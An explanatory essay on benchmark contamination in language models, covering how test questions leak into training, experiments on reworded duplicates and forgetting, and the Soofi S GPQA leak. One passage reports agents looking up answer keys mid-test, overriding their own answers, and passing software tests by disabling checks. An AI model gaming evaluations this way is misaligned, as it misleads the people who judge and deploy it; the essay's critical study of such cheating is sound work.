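# Whether benchmark contamination gives a false sense of how well AI models generalise

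## What a benchmark score is meant to show and how contamination distorts it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions. Other benchmarks ask a model to write short programs, fix bugs in real software or answer questions from medical exams. Developers publish the scores when they announce a model, and technology executives recite them to shareholders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

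Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close equivalents in a model's training data or in material the model can look up during the test. A contaminated score can overstate how well the model will do on anything else. Developers who trust the score may release a model they believe is robust, then see it fail on new inputs.

### Why a score on unseen questions means anything

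During training, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples, called the training data. A language model trains mostly on text, starting with web pages, books and computer code, followed by worked problems and sample conversations. A model that fits its training data well may have learned a rule that also works on other cases, or it may have memorised the examples. Its score on the training data doesn't show which. Researchers therefore keep some questions out of training, as a held-out test set, and count how many of those the model gets right. Generalisation means success on cases the model did not train on.

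Using a test score to predict future performance relies on an assumption about where the questions come from. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes the textbook case, in which the training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution, like a single large pool of cases. The patterns the model found in training then appear in the test at the same rate, and will appear again in later draws from the pool.

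Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, define the population loss, L_D, as the probability that a model errs on a new case from the distribution D. Researchers usually can't measure L_D, so they estimate it with L_S, the share of errors on a test set S. If the model does not depend on S, the two differ only by chance. At 95% confidence, the difference is at most about one percentage point in either direction with 10,000 test items, and about four with 500.

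Contamination breaks the condition that a model be developed independently of the test set. So does adaptive overfitting, in which developers never train on the test but repeatedly choose between models by their scores on it. Statisticians used to recommend keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet, and language models now train on internet data. As the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay points out, evaluators therefore do not know what a model has already been trained on when they test it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the situation to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other with prior access to the answer key.

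Even an uncontaminated score covers only cases from the same pool as the test questions. A model tested on medical exam questions, which give a tidy history and a few answer options, may later face a patient who types two misspelt sentences and leaves out the symptom that matters. This difference between test inputs and real inputs is called distribution shift. A model is robust if it maintains its performance when someone rewords or perturbs the inputs or draws them from a different source. Sculley and colleagues call it a truism that models are hard to move from research into products because real inputs often do not come from the training distribution. A model can therefore disappoint its users without any contamination, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing the effects of contamination from those of distribution shift.

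### How test questions reach a model

The simplest form of contamination is an exact duplicate, a training item that matches a test item word for word apart from formatting. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a clear case in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish what they train on. One of its training datasets held about half of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which its developers reported scores. The developers have since corrected the error. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for very large text collections, distinguishes copies that reproduce the question and answer in the benchmark's own format from copies where the answer follows the question in ordinary prose. Most of the leaked entries it found contained both question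 and answer.

Reworded test items are harder to find in training data than exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a training item that is worded differently from a test item, but where learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They call contamination by such items soft contamination. In their example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, the task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, meaning a list with other lists inside it. The training data contained another programmer's function for the same task, with different variable names, a different description and a different method. A search for matching strings of words would miss it.

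This may not count as a leak, since flattening a list is a standard exercise that any genuine collection of Python code will include. Angulo and colleagues argue that prior access becomes contamination when it lets the system reach the score by some route other than the ability its developers claim for it. By that test, the duplicate does no harm if the claim is that the model knows common Python routines, but it makes the item invalid if the claim is that the model can work out programs for problems it has not met. Sculley and colleagues think the second kind of claim is the one people care about with generative AI, and on that view near-copies matter almost as much as copies.

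Translation works in much the same way. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes how the company checked its training data against about thirty benchmarks. Several problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, appeared in the data in Chinese. Some of them also asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A well-known travel puzzle appeared with a distance of 50 metres instead of the test's 500. NVIDIA removed these items before training.

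In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can benefit from having seen benchmark questions in translation. They deliberately overtrained LLaMA3-8B, a small open model, on a Spanish translation of MMLU, and its score on the English original rose from 64% to 81%. Because the exposure was extreme, this result doesn't show how large the effect usually is. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) cites evidence that transfer also happens in the other direction, with models contaminated on an English dataset scoring higher on its translations. If a language has only one translated benchmark, a leak therefore removes the only evidence of competence in that language.

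A third source of contamination is people discussing the questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that keep a problem's structure but change its surface details. Medical exams are especially exposed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, describe how medical exam questions circulate through forums, question banks and exam-preparation sites. Even a benchmark whose questions are unpublished can be contaminated. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics test built from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports are on the web with the answers in them, so the model may simply recall which answer goes with which case.

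The last route does not involve training. AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser over many steps, may find the answer during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, checked the logs of three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers from the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. In one log, the agent replaced its own calculated answer with the one it had found. Wang and colleagues recorded the same behaviour on a medical question, with the answer coming from a page on the study-help site Chegg.

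A similar problem occurs in software tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a research post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman found agents consulting newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. They saw this in very few logs, at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Searching is legitimate in ordinary work, but a user's new problem has no answer key online, so success by lookup does not carry over. Because the leak happens during a particular run, a benchmark's makers cannot certify in advance that a score is free of it.

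Hamin and Edelman distinguish contamination from what they call grader gaming, where an agent exploits a weakness in the scoring. Some agents, for instance, passed software tests by disabling the checks. The score is then wrong even though nothing about the answer has leaked, and correcting it takes a better scoring rule, not cleaner training data.

### Splitting the distance between benchmark and use

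When a model does worse in use than its benchmark score suggested, contamination is one of several possible causes. Recht and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they built new test sets for image recognition and saw accuracy fall. They split the fall into parts due to adaptation to the old test, differences between the old and new sources of images, and chance. We can similarly split the drop from benchmark score to performance in use into three gaps.

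- The overfitting gap is the score on the public test minus the score on fresh questions made the same way.
- The shift gap is the score on those fresh questions minus the score on inputs met in use, under the same scoring rule.
- The grading gap is success in use by the benchmark's scoring rule minus success by the standard users apply.

They add up exactly to the whole distance, because each starts from the score at which the one before it ends.

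Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, of which 100 have leaked. The model answers 95% of the leaked questions correctly and 60% of the others, so it gets 95 + 240 = 335 right and its developer reports 67%. If the leaked questions were no easier than the rest, the model would score 60% on a clean test of the same kind.

| What the evaluator measures | Score (invented) | Gap from the row above |
|---|---|---|
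| Public benchmark | 67% | – |
| Fresh questions made the same way | 60% | Overfitting gap: 7 points |
| Inputs met in use, benchmark's scoring rule | 45% | Shift gap: 15 points |
| Inputs met in use, users' own standard | 35% | Grading gap: 10 points |

The announcement led users to expect a 67% success rate, but the model succeeds only 35% of the time for them. Contamination explains 7 of the 32 percentage points lost, and the model would have lost the other 25 even with uncontaminated training data.

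Contamination inflates the score by the leaked share of the test multiplied by the extra success rate on leaked questions, here 0.2 × 35 = 7 points. If 300 of the 500 questions had leaked, the same model would have scored 81%, and contamination would account for 21 points out of 46.

The overfitting gap is harder to measure in practice than the table suggests. If an evaluator compared 500 public questions with 500 fresh ones, chance could move the difference by about six points either way, so a true gap of seven would be hard to distinguish from chance. The fresh questions may also be slightly harder. Recht and colleagues carefully copied the original procedures and still concluded that most of the drop they saw was probably due to harder images rather than overfitting.

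The overfitting gap can also understate the harm from contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalisation for gains that reach unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 4 of the model's 60 points on fresh questions came from practice on near-copies and don't carry over to actual use. Contamination would then explain 11 of the 32 lost points, but the overfitting gap would still be 7. The other 4 would be counted in the shift gap, where an evaluator would probably attribute them to unfamiliar inputs. The overfitting gap is thus a reasonable first estimate of the harm from contamination, but it can be too high or too low.

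### The argument in five links

The claim that contamination gives developers a false sense of security is a causal chain:

1. Test data leaks into training, or into what the model can reach during the test.
2. The leak raises the score.
3. Developers read the score as generalisation.
4. They release the model because of it.
5. The model fails on new data for that reason.

Benchmark data does leak into training data. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, collected reports from 23 contributors and counted 432 cases of contamination, including any overlap above zero. Developers can still filter leaked items out of their training data. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's search matched a quarter of the MATH-500 problems but found no matches for eight other benchmarks, most of them recent.

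Leaked questions also don't always raise the score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models generally did significantly better on leaked questions from ARC and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice benchmarks, while leaks from MMLU made little difference. Counting leaked questions is therefore not enough to tell how much they affected the results.

The links about developers differ because they concern what people believe and why they act. Reddy and Karmakar warn that evaluations which mix memorisation with generalisation risk overstating what a system can safely do in deployment. But a developer who knows the benchmark has leaked may discount the score or rely on private tests. Angulo and colleagues state that models are deployed on the basis of claimed performance, latency and cost. This is an assertion about the industry, and latency and cost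 have nothing to do with test questions.

A contaminated model that fails in use has not necessarily failed because of contamination. In the invented example, suppose the developer had decided to release the model if it scored at least 65%. A clean score of 60% would have stopped the release, so the 7 points added by contamination were decisive, even though they make up less than a quarter of the shortfall. If the threshold had been 55%, the developer would have released the model anyway, and users would have seen the same 35% performance.

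Two views dispute this account. One holds that contamination does little lasting harm because its effect fades and benchmarks still put models in roughly the right order. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay reports a similar pattern in image classifiers, whose rankings carried over to new datasets although their absolute scores did not. The other view holds that benchmarks mislead mainly for other reasons, above all poor construct validity, which means that a test may not measure the ability it is said to measure, even when the training data is clean. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) raises this concern.

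## The case that contaminated scores overstate generalisation

Developers have a standard way of checking whether leaked test questions affect a model's benchmark score. They separate the questions that overlap with the training data from those that don't, then compare the model's score on the clean questions with its score on all of them. If the two are close, they conclude that contamination had little effect. But training on the leaked questions may also improve the model's answers to the clean ones. Both scores would then rise together, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

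*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-3 with and without the benchmark questions that potentially overlapped with its training data. On a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half the questions were potential overlaps, yet removing them usually changed the score only negligibly. OpenAI concluded that either its search had substantially overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. Meta made a similar comparison in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It found high contamination and large gains from it on PiQA and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense, but no gain on the mathematics benchmark MATH. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so many questions overlapped with the training data that Meta could not estimate the gain properly. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger Llama models gained more per percentage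 point of contamination on almost every benchmark, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Outsiders can rarely repeat such checks. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 models and found that most had no public figures on overlap. Third parties couldn't measure it because they had no access to the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore studied Olmo 3, whose training data is open.

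### Searching for reworded questions

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 GB of Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of questions from four benchmarks: MBPP, ZebraLogic, MuSR and a set of competitive programming problems from CodeForces. The data included a random 1% of the text from the first and largest phase of training, and all the datasets from the later phases that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The MuSR questions they used are 250 long murder mysteries in which the model must work out which of two suspects is the killer.

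In the first of the search's two stages, an embedding model turned every text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. The researchers compared lists by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when each is treated as an arrow in space. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, the researchers took 100 candidates per training dataset from the closest 0.1% of texts.

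Similar texts are often not duplicates, so the second stage used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge which pairs were semantic duplicates. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged. Between 60% and 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, compared with almost none of those below about 0.35.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers found few rewordings of ZebraLogic puzzles, but exact copies covered at least 49.5% of the test set, and 70% or more of the puzzles on grids of 4×4 and larger. They found no duplicates of MuSR.

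The researchers call the MBPP and CodeForces figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates that they had identified by hand. But the judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in the hand-labelled sample of 190 pairs, and one such error among several hundred candidates is enough to make a problem count as contaminated. The MBPP result holds despite these errors, because about 40% of the candidates were duplicates. The CodeForces result is less reliable, because the search found only a few duplicates per problem and the judge also accepted training problems that merely supplied the key insight for the test problem.

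### Why standard filters miss them

Most filters look for shared strings of text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or word fragments, and a 13-gram filter removes training items that share a 13-gram with a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several developers' published filters, added some standard alternatives, and ran them all on the duplicates they had confirmed.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
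|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared string of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (estimates overall overlap) with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings | not run | 0.20% |
| All of them together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

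No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Olmo 3's developers had already cleaned their data and so removed many of the copies that a string search can catch, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the filters. The table therefore shows how little a second round of filtering would achieve, rather than what share of all leaks a filter stops.

### Training on half a benchmark

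To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split each of three benchmarks in half. They finetuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model a little further) on duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also tested it on a related control benchmark, which might show whether any improvement was more general.

The researchers made the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR, they generated new stories from the logical outline of the original mystery. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote different Python solutions. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than Olmo 3, wrote worked reasoning for Olmo 3 to learn from.

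| Benchmark (control) | Finetuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates (new story) | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
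| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates (paraphrase) | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

The best evidence for this argument comes from MuSR. The model's score rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, whether it had trained on exact copies or new stories. Memorised answers can't explain a gain on mysteries it had never seen, so it must have learned something about how MuSR mysteries work. Its score on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues also finetuned the model on the training texts most similar to MuSR questions, and this barely changed its score. But none of those texts was much like a MuSR mystery, so the comparison can't show whether the model needed duplicates or whether any new MuSR-style mysteries would have worked as well.

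Some of the gain also came from the teacher, the model that wrote the worked reasoning used in training. When the researchers used reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, the score on the whole benchmark rose to only about 82%, instead of 86–87%. Reworded questions that end up in training data by accident don't necessarily come with such good explanations.

On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied problems, as one would expect from memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves of the benchmark by 7 to 9 points. They also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, by almost 12 points, which looks more like a real improvement in basic programming than shallow generalisation. The samples are small, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

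The ZebraLogic results are weaker still. Exact copies raised the score, paraphrases barely changed it, and puzzles altered in all three ways lowered it to about 28% on both halves. The researchers suggest that the altered puzzles were too different from the originals. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were also not new to Olmo 3, because they had leaked into its original training data.

Olmo 3's scores during training give a rough idea of how much that earlier leak helped. The model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first phase of assistant training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third. The researchers found the copies in the data for the third phase but found none in the data for the second. Even if the leak caused all of the last rise, it added only 4.5 points, or about 9 points on the leaked half. The model had gained more than twice as much in the second phase, a gain that Spiesberger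 and colleagues attribute to better logical reasoning in general.

### Why a clean subset can look reassuring

A little algebra shows how contamination affects the usual check. Let *b* be the score the model would get without contamination, *c* the share of questions that leaked, *s* the number of points contamination adds on the leaked questions, and *u* the number it adds on the others.

- The score on the whole benchmark is *b* + *cs* + (1 − *c*)*u*.
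- The score on the clean questions is *b* + *u*.
- The check measures the difference between them, which is *c*(*s* − *u*).

When exact duplicates of half of MuSR leak into training, the model's score rises by 21.9 points on the leaked questions and 21.3 on the rest. It scores 87.6% on the whole benchmark and 87.3% on the clean half, so comparing the two scores reveals only 0.3 points of inflation when the true figure is 21.6. The same check is much more accurate for MBPP, where exact duplicates raise the score by 16.6 points on leaked questions and 2.4 on the rest, and the check detects 7.1 of the 9.5 points of inflation. The check works when models memorise, but it misses gains that carry over from leaked questions to the rest of the benchmark. The overfitting gap misses these gains too, because they would raise the model's score on fresh questions by about as much as on the clean half.

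A more basic difficulty is that the developer may not be able to tell which questions are clean. If every MBPP problem has a duplicate in the training data and the filter finds almost none of these duplicates, the supposedly clean subset is as contaminated as the rest.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models, which have not yet had assistant training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, released in 2026, continued with other questions from the same test set, often in order and with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, including a typo in one of the problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks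 fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first of the four models to last.

That correction is deliberately harsh, since the model could probably have answered some of those questions anyway. On OpenBookQA it cuts ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%. The same figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 97% of the questions it did not reproduce, against 99% of those it did. The usual check would therefore put the inflation at about one point, while the harsh correction puts it at 84. The scores alone don't show whether ERNIE also trained on the remaining questions, whether training on the reproduced ones helped it answer them, or whether the test is easy for a model of this quality.

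Not every model showed heavy leakage. The DeepSeek and Tencent models lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points under the harsh correction, and Xiaomi's lost 5. But Qin and colleagues also found signs of leaks in the later training of an agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, it mentioned requirements that appear only in the hidden scoring tests. Its predecessor did so on one task. When the researchers separately asked the model to list its instructions for harmonising a tune, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which are not in the task description.

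### Contamination at realistic rates

Training a model only on duplicates exaggerates their effect, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a lower proportion. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training items. To match that rate, they took 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's assistant training and replaced 500 of them with reworded MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 questions. They then trained three models on this mixture and, for comparison, on the original 10,000 examples.

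After ten passes through the data, the contaminated version of each model scored 13 to 17 points higher on the 125 mysteries covered in its training. It also scored higher on the 125 unseen mysteries, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B. On the unseen mysteries, rewordings and exact copies had statistically indistinguishable effects for the two Qwen models, but exact copies gave no gain for Olmo 3.

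The Olmo 3 result needs some care because more than half of the final gap comes from a decline in the clean version. The contaminated and clean versions were level on unseen questions after five passes, but by the tenth the clean version had dropped from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen results are firmer, because their clean versions improved and the contaminated ones still finished well ahead. A draft of the study on co-author Gavin Leech's website, titled *soft contamination*, gives the effect at realistic contamination rates as 18 to 22 points, about twice the current figure.

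It's debatable how realistic the rate is. The researchers took it from MBPP, a set of standard exercises, and applied it to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data they searched. Because they duplicated 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data. They also tested the models straight after this training, with no later training phase in which the models could forget it. On the other hand, developers now often generate rewordings on purpose to get more training data, and the researchers expect closed training sets to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's.

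### How shallow the gains are

The claim that these gains are shallow depends on poor control benchmarks. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing would give about 24%. A model that scores so close to chance may not score higher even if its reasoning has improved. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The model could do HumanEval, the control most similar to its corresponding benchmark, and its score there rose. In the realistic experiment, the contaminated Qwen3 model also improved modestly on TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a flat control score is only weak evidence that nothing carried over.

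All the models in these experiments had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the leading commercial models are far larger. In the main experiments, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which takes less computation than full training, so full training might give gains of a different size. They conclude that benchmark gains are confounded, and so partly shallow, but not illusory. They warn readers against using their results to debunk what language models can do.

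They also raise a more fundamental objection to their own work, which is that a developer may not need a model that copes with unfamiliar tasks if the training data can include examples of every common task. The usefulness of current models may show that this works. They reply that, in that case, developers should openly drop the assumption that test questions are new to the model, and that even being very good at filling in between known examples may not amount to coping with new ones.

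The objection is stronger for some benchmarks than for others. Practice on MBPP-style exercises is useful in itself, but hardly anyone needs a model to solve the short murder mysteries in MuSR. MuSR scores matter only as a sign of broader reasoning ability, and they become a less reliable sign when a 20-point gain doesn't carry over to other tasks.

### Tiny models above the leaders

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of contamination in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*. They trained six small, old models, the largest with 220 million parameters, directly on test questions. The questions came from the short version of HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University with a public leaderboard. They cover ten areas, including medicine, law, translation and mathematics, and anyone can download them.

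In one experiment, researchers trained each model on nine of ten tests and held back the last. A version of the language model BART with only 69 million parameters beat the leaderboard's best score on all nine tests it had trained on. On MMLU it got 88.5%, against 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader in May 2025. On OpenBookQA, which it had not trained on, it scored zero, against 97.2% for the leader. Models trained on a single test showed much the same pattern. One scored 94.7% on the test it had trained on and averaged 4.9% on the others.

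A score of zero is worse than guessing, which should give about 25% on questions with four options. The model evidently wasn't producing answers in the required form, so the drop in score exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Hasan and colleagues describe their set-up as a deliberate worst case and leave open how larger models would behave. The experiment shows that a leaderboard position is uninformative without knowledge of how the model was trained. It is weaker evidence that developers mislead themselves, because anyone who tried such a model on a new kind of question would immediately notice that it was useless.

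### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

A German case from July 2026 is closer to what the argument describes, because the developers didn't know about the leak. A consortium of research institutes and companies built Soofi S, a language model for German and English, with government funding. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the launch results included a 9.6-point lead over an Nvidia model with the same architecture on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA set of graduate-level science questions. Soon afterwards, people examining the published training data found reworded GPQA questions in English and in machine-translated German.

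The developers confirmed the leak and explained it in a revised version of their technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). They had meant to include rewordings of the official practice questions for 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no practice questions, but its test questions sit in a file with the default label "train", so the software that assembled the data treated them as practice questions. An audit found that the same mistake had added three other benchmarks to the data, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

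During the last main phase of training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond had risen from 32.3% to 43.4%. The developers were tracking it and saw nothing odd, since there was no sudden jump and other scores were rising by similar amounts, including an 18.3-point gain on HumanEval. They described the inflation as "indistinguishable, at the trajectory level, from genuine capability gains". Nobody has trained a clean version of the model, so it's unclear how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak. The case does show that a team can watch a contaminated score improve and take it for ordinary progress. The leak was discovered only because the consortium had published its data.

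Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from all their results and released a corrected dataset. Their software now checks each source against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, which should prevent the same error. They also screen the final data for n-grams shared with the tests. Evidence from Olmo 3 suggests this screening would miss most rewordings, and it is unlikely to catch an English question translated into German.

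Even the dataset the consortium had intended to use would have given models practice on the kinds of questions found in 25 benchmarks. Such practice raised MuSR scores on unseen mysteries. It can make a model's scores on those benchmarks a poorer guide to its performance elsewhere, although it is not contamination, since the official practice questions exist for training.

The leak probably made no difference to the release of Soofi S. GPQA was one benchmark among many, and the developers report that the rankings stayed the same when they recalculated the averages without it. The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, also tested the model on questions it had withheld from training and confirmed the results.

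## The case that contamination fades and benchmarks still rank models correctly

Some researchers think contamination is often harmless, as it seems to have been for the ranking of Soofi S. They argue that models forget leaked questions as training continues, so the finished model gains little from them. They also argue that benchmarks tend to rank models correctly even when the scores are too high.

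### Forgetting during pretraining

The main evidence that models forget benchmark questions seen in training comes from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025). They trained language models from scratch and deliberately added benchmark questions to the training text. Their experiments cover pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

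Whether a model forgets depends on how much text it trains on relative to its size. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Research on the 2022 model Chinchilla suggested that a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters. Bordt and colleagues use that amount as a unit, so a model with 1 billion parameters has trained for one Chinchilla after 20 billion tokens and for five after 100 billion. Many recent models train on much more text for their size. OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, trained for 17.5 Chinchillas, and Llama 3 70B trained for more than ten.

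The researchers took questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training text and inserted each of the others at random points in it, between 4 and 144 times. The table gives the accuracy of four models after one Chinchilla of training.

| Model size (parameters) | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
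|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

At this length of training, contamination matters. The 774-million-parameter model got 49% of the new questions right and 65% of those it had seen four times. The researchers estimate that even one copy of each question could add up to 3 points, although 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of that model's training text.

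Longer training can reduce the effect of contamination. When the smallest model was trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, including 12 copies of some benchmark questions, it scored 18 points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, 12 copies made no detectable difference.

To test whether forgetting was the reason, the researchers trained the smallest model again, with all the copies of the leaked questions placed between the first and second Chinchilla and only ordinary text after that. After one Chinchilla of ordinary text, the model still did better on all the leaked questions, including those that had appeared only four times. After five, it had no measurable advantage even on questions that had appeared 144 times.

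They then took a larger model, a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, and trained it on four copies of every question from four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After ordinary training for 13% of the remaining run, 87% of that gain was gone. The model kept an advantage of about 2 points on HellaSwag and PiQA, and no significant advantage on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy. A version with about a sixth as many parameters needed about a sixth as much text to forget, so the amount of text needed seems to grow in proportion to a model's size.

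Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that slightly shrinks all the parameters each time the training program updates them. Let λ be the strength of the decay and γ the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates. Each step multiplies the existing parameters by 1 − γλ. After *T* further steps at a constant learning rate, the direct contribution of an earlier update has therefore shrunk to this fraction of its original size:

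(1 − γλ)^*T*

The fraction falls to ε or below once *T* reaches ln(1/ε)/(γλ). For example, with a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, an update shrinks to 5% of its original size in about 100,000 steps.

In the smallest model, the advantage from leaked questions disappeared faster than this fraction shrank. Bordt and colleagues therefore use weight decay as a cautious estimate of forgetting in models they couldn't afford to train. By this estimate, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training by the end, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. The estimate is rough because an early update also affects the course of later training, and this indirect influence may not decay at the same rate. For Llama 3, it also gives little information about the other 90% of the data.

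Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, partly replicated the result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data and ran ten experiments on it at once, including one on contamination. The model did only about one point better on questions it had seen four times, but 19 points better on those it had seen 144 times. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a model can forget 144 copies, because the leaks stopped early in that experiment but continued throughout training in this one. A long training run therefore doesn't protect against questions that keep reappearing.

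### Leaks that come late or in other words

Models need new text to fully forget leaked questions. When Bordt and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the leak, its advantage on the leaked questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, even better than when most copies came near the end.

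Common exercises are likely to appear throughout a model's pretraining data. Programmers have been posting solutions to tasks like those in MBPP for decades, which fits with the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found for every MBPP problem. A model therefore probably has less chance to forget such exercises than a question that leaked once.

Leaks near the end of training are a different problem, because little clean text follows them. The leaked ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3 and the signs of leaked tests in Kimi K3.1 Pro both come from later training. Bordt and colleagues studied only pretraining, and they warn that forgetting works differently during finetuning on a small dataset or repeated passes over the same data. Bordt and Pawelczyk found direct evidence that later data has more effect. They added a faint pattern of random noise to some of the training data, and the pattern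 was easier to detect in the finished model when it appeared later in training.

This helps explain why the experiments on soft contamination gave such different results. Spiesberger and colleagues tested their models straight after finetuning, so the models had no chance to forget. Their results don't show how much of the gain would have remained after training on another few hundred billion tokens of ordinary text, but a developer who finetunes a model and then releases it won't do that extra training either.

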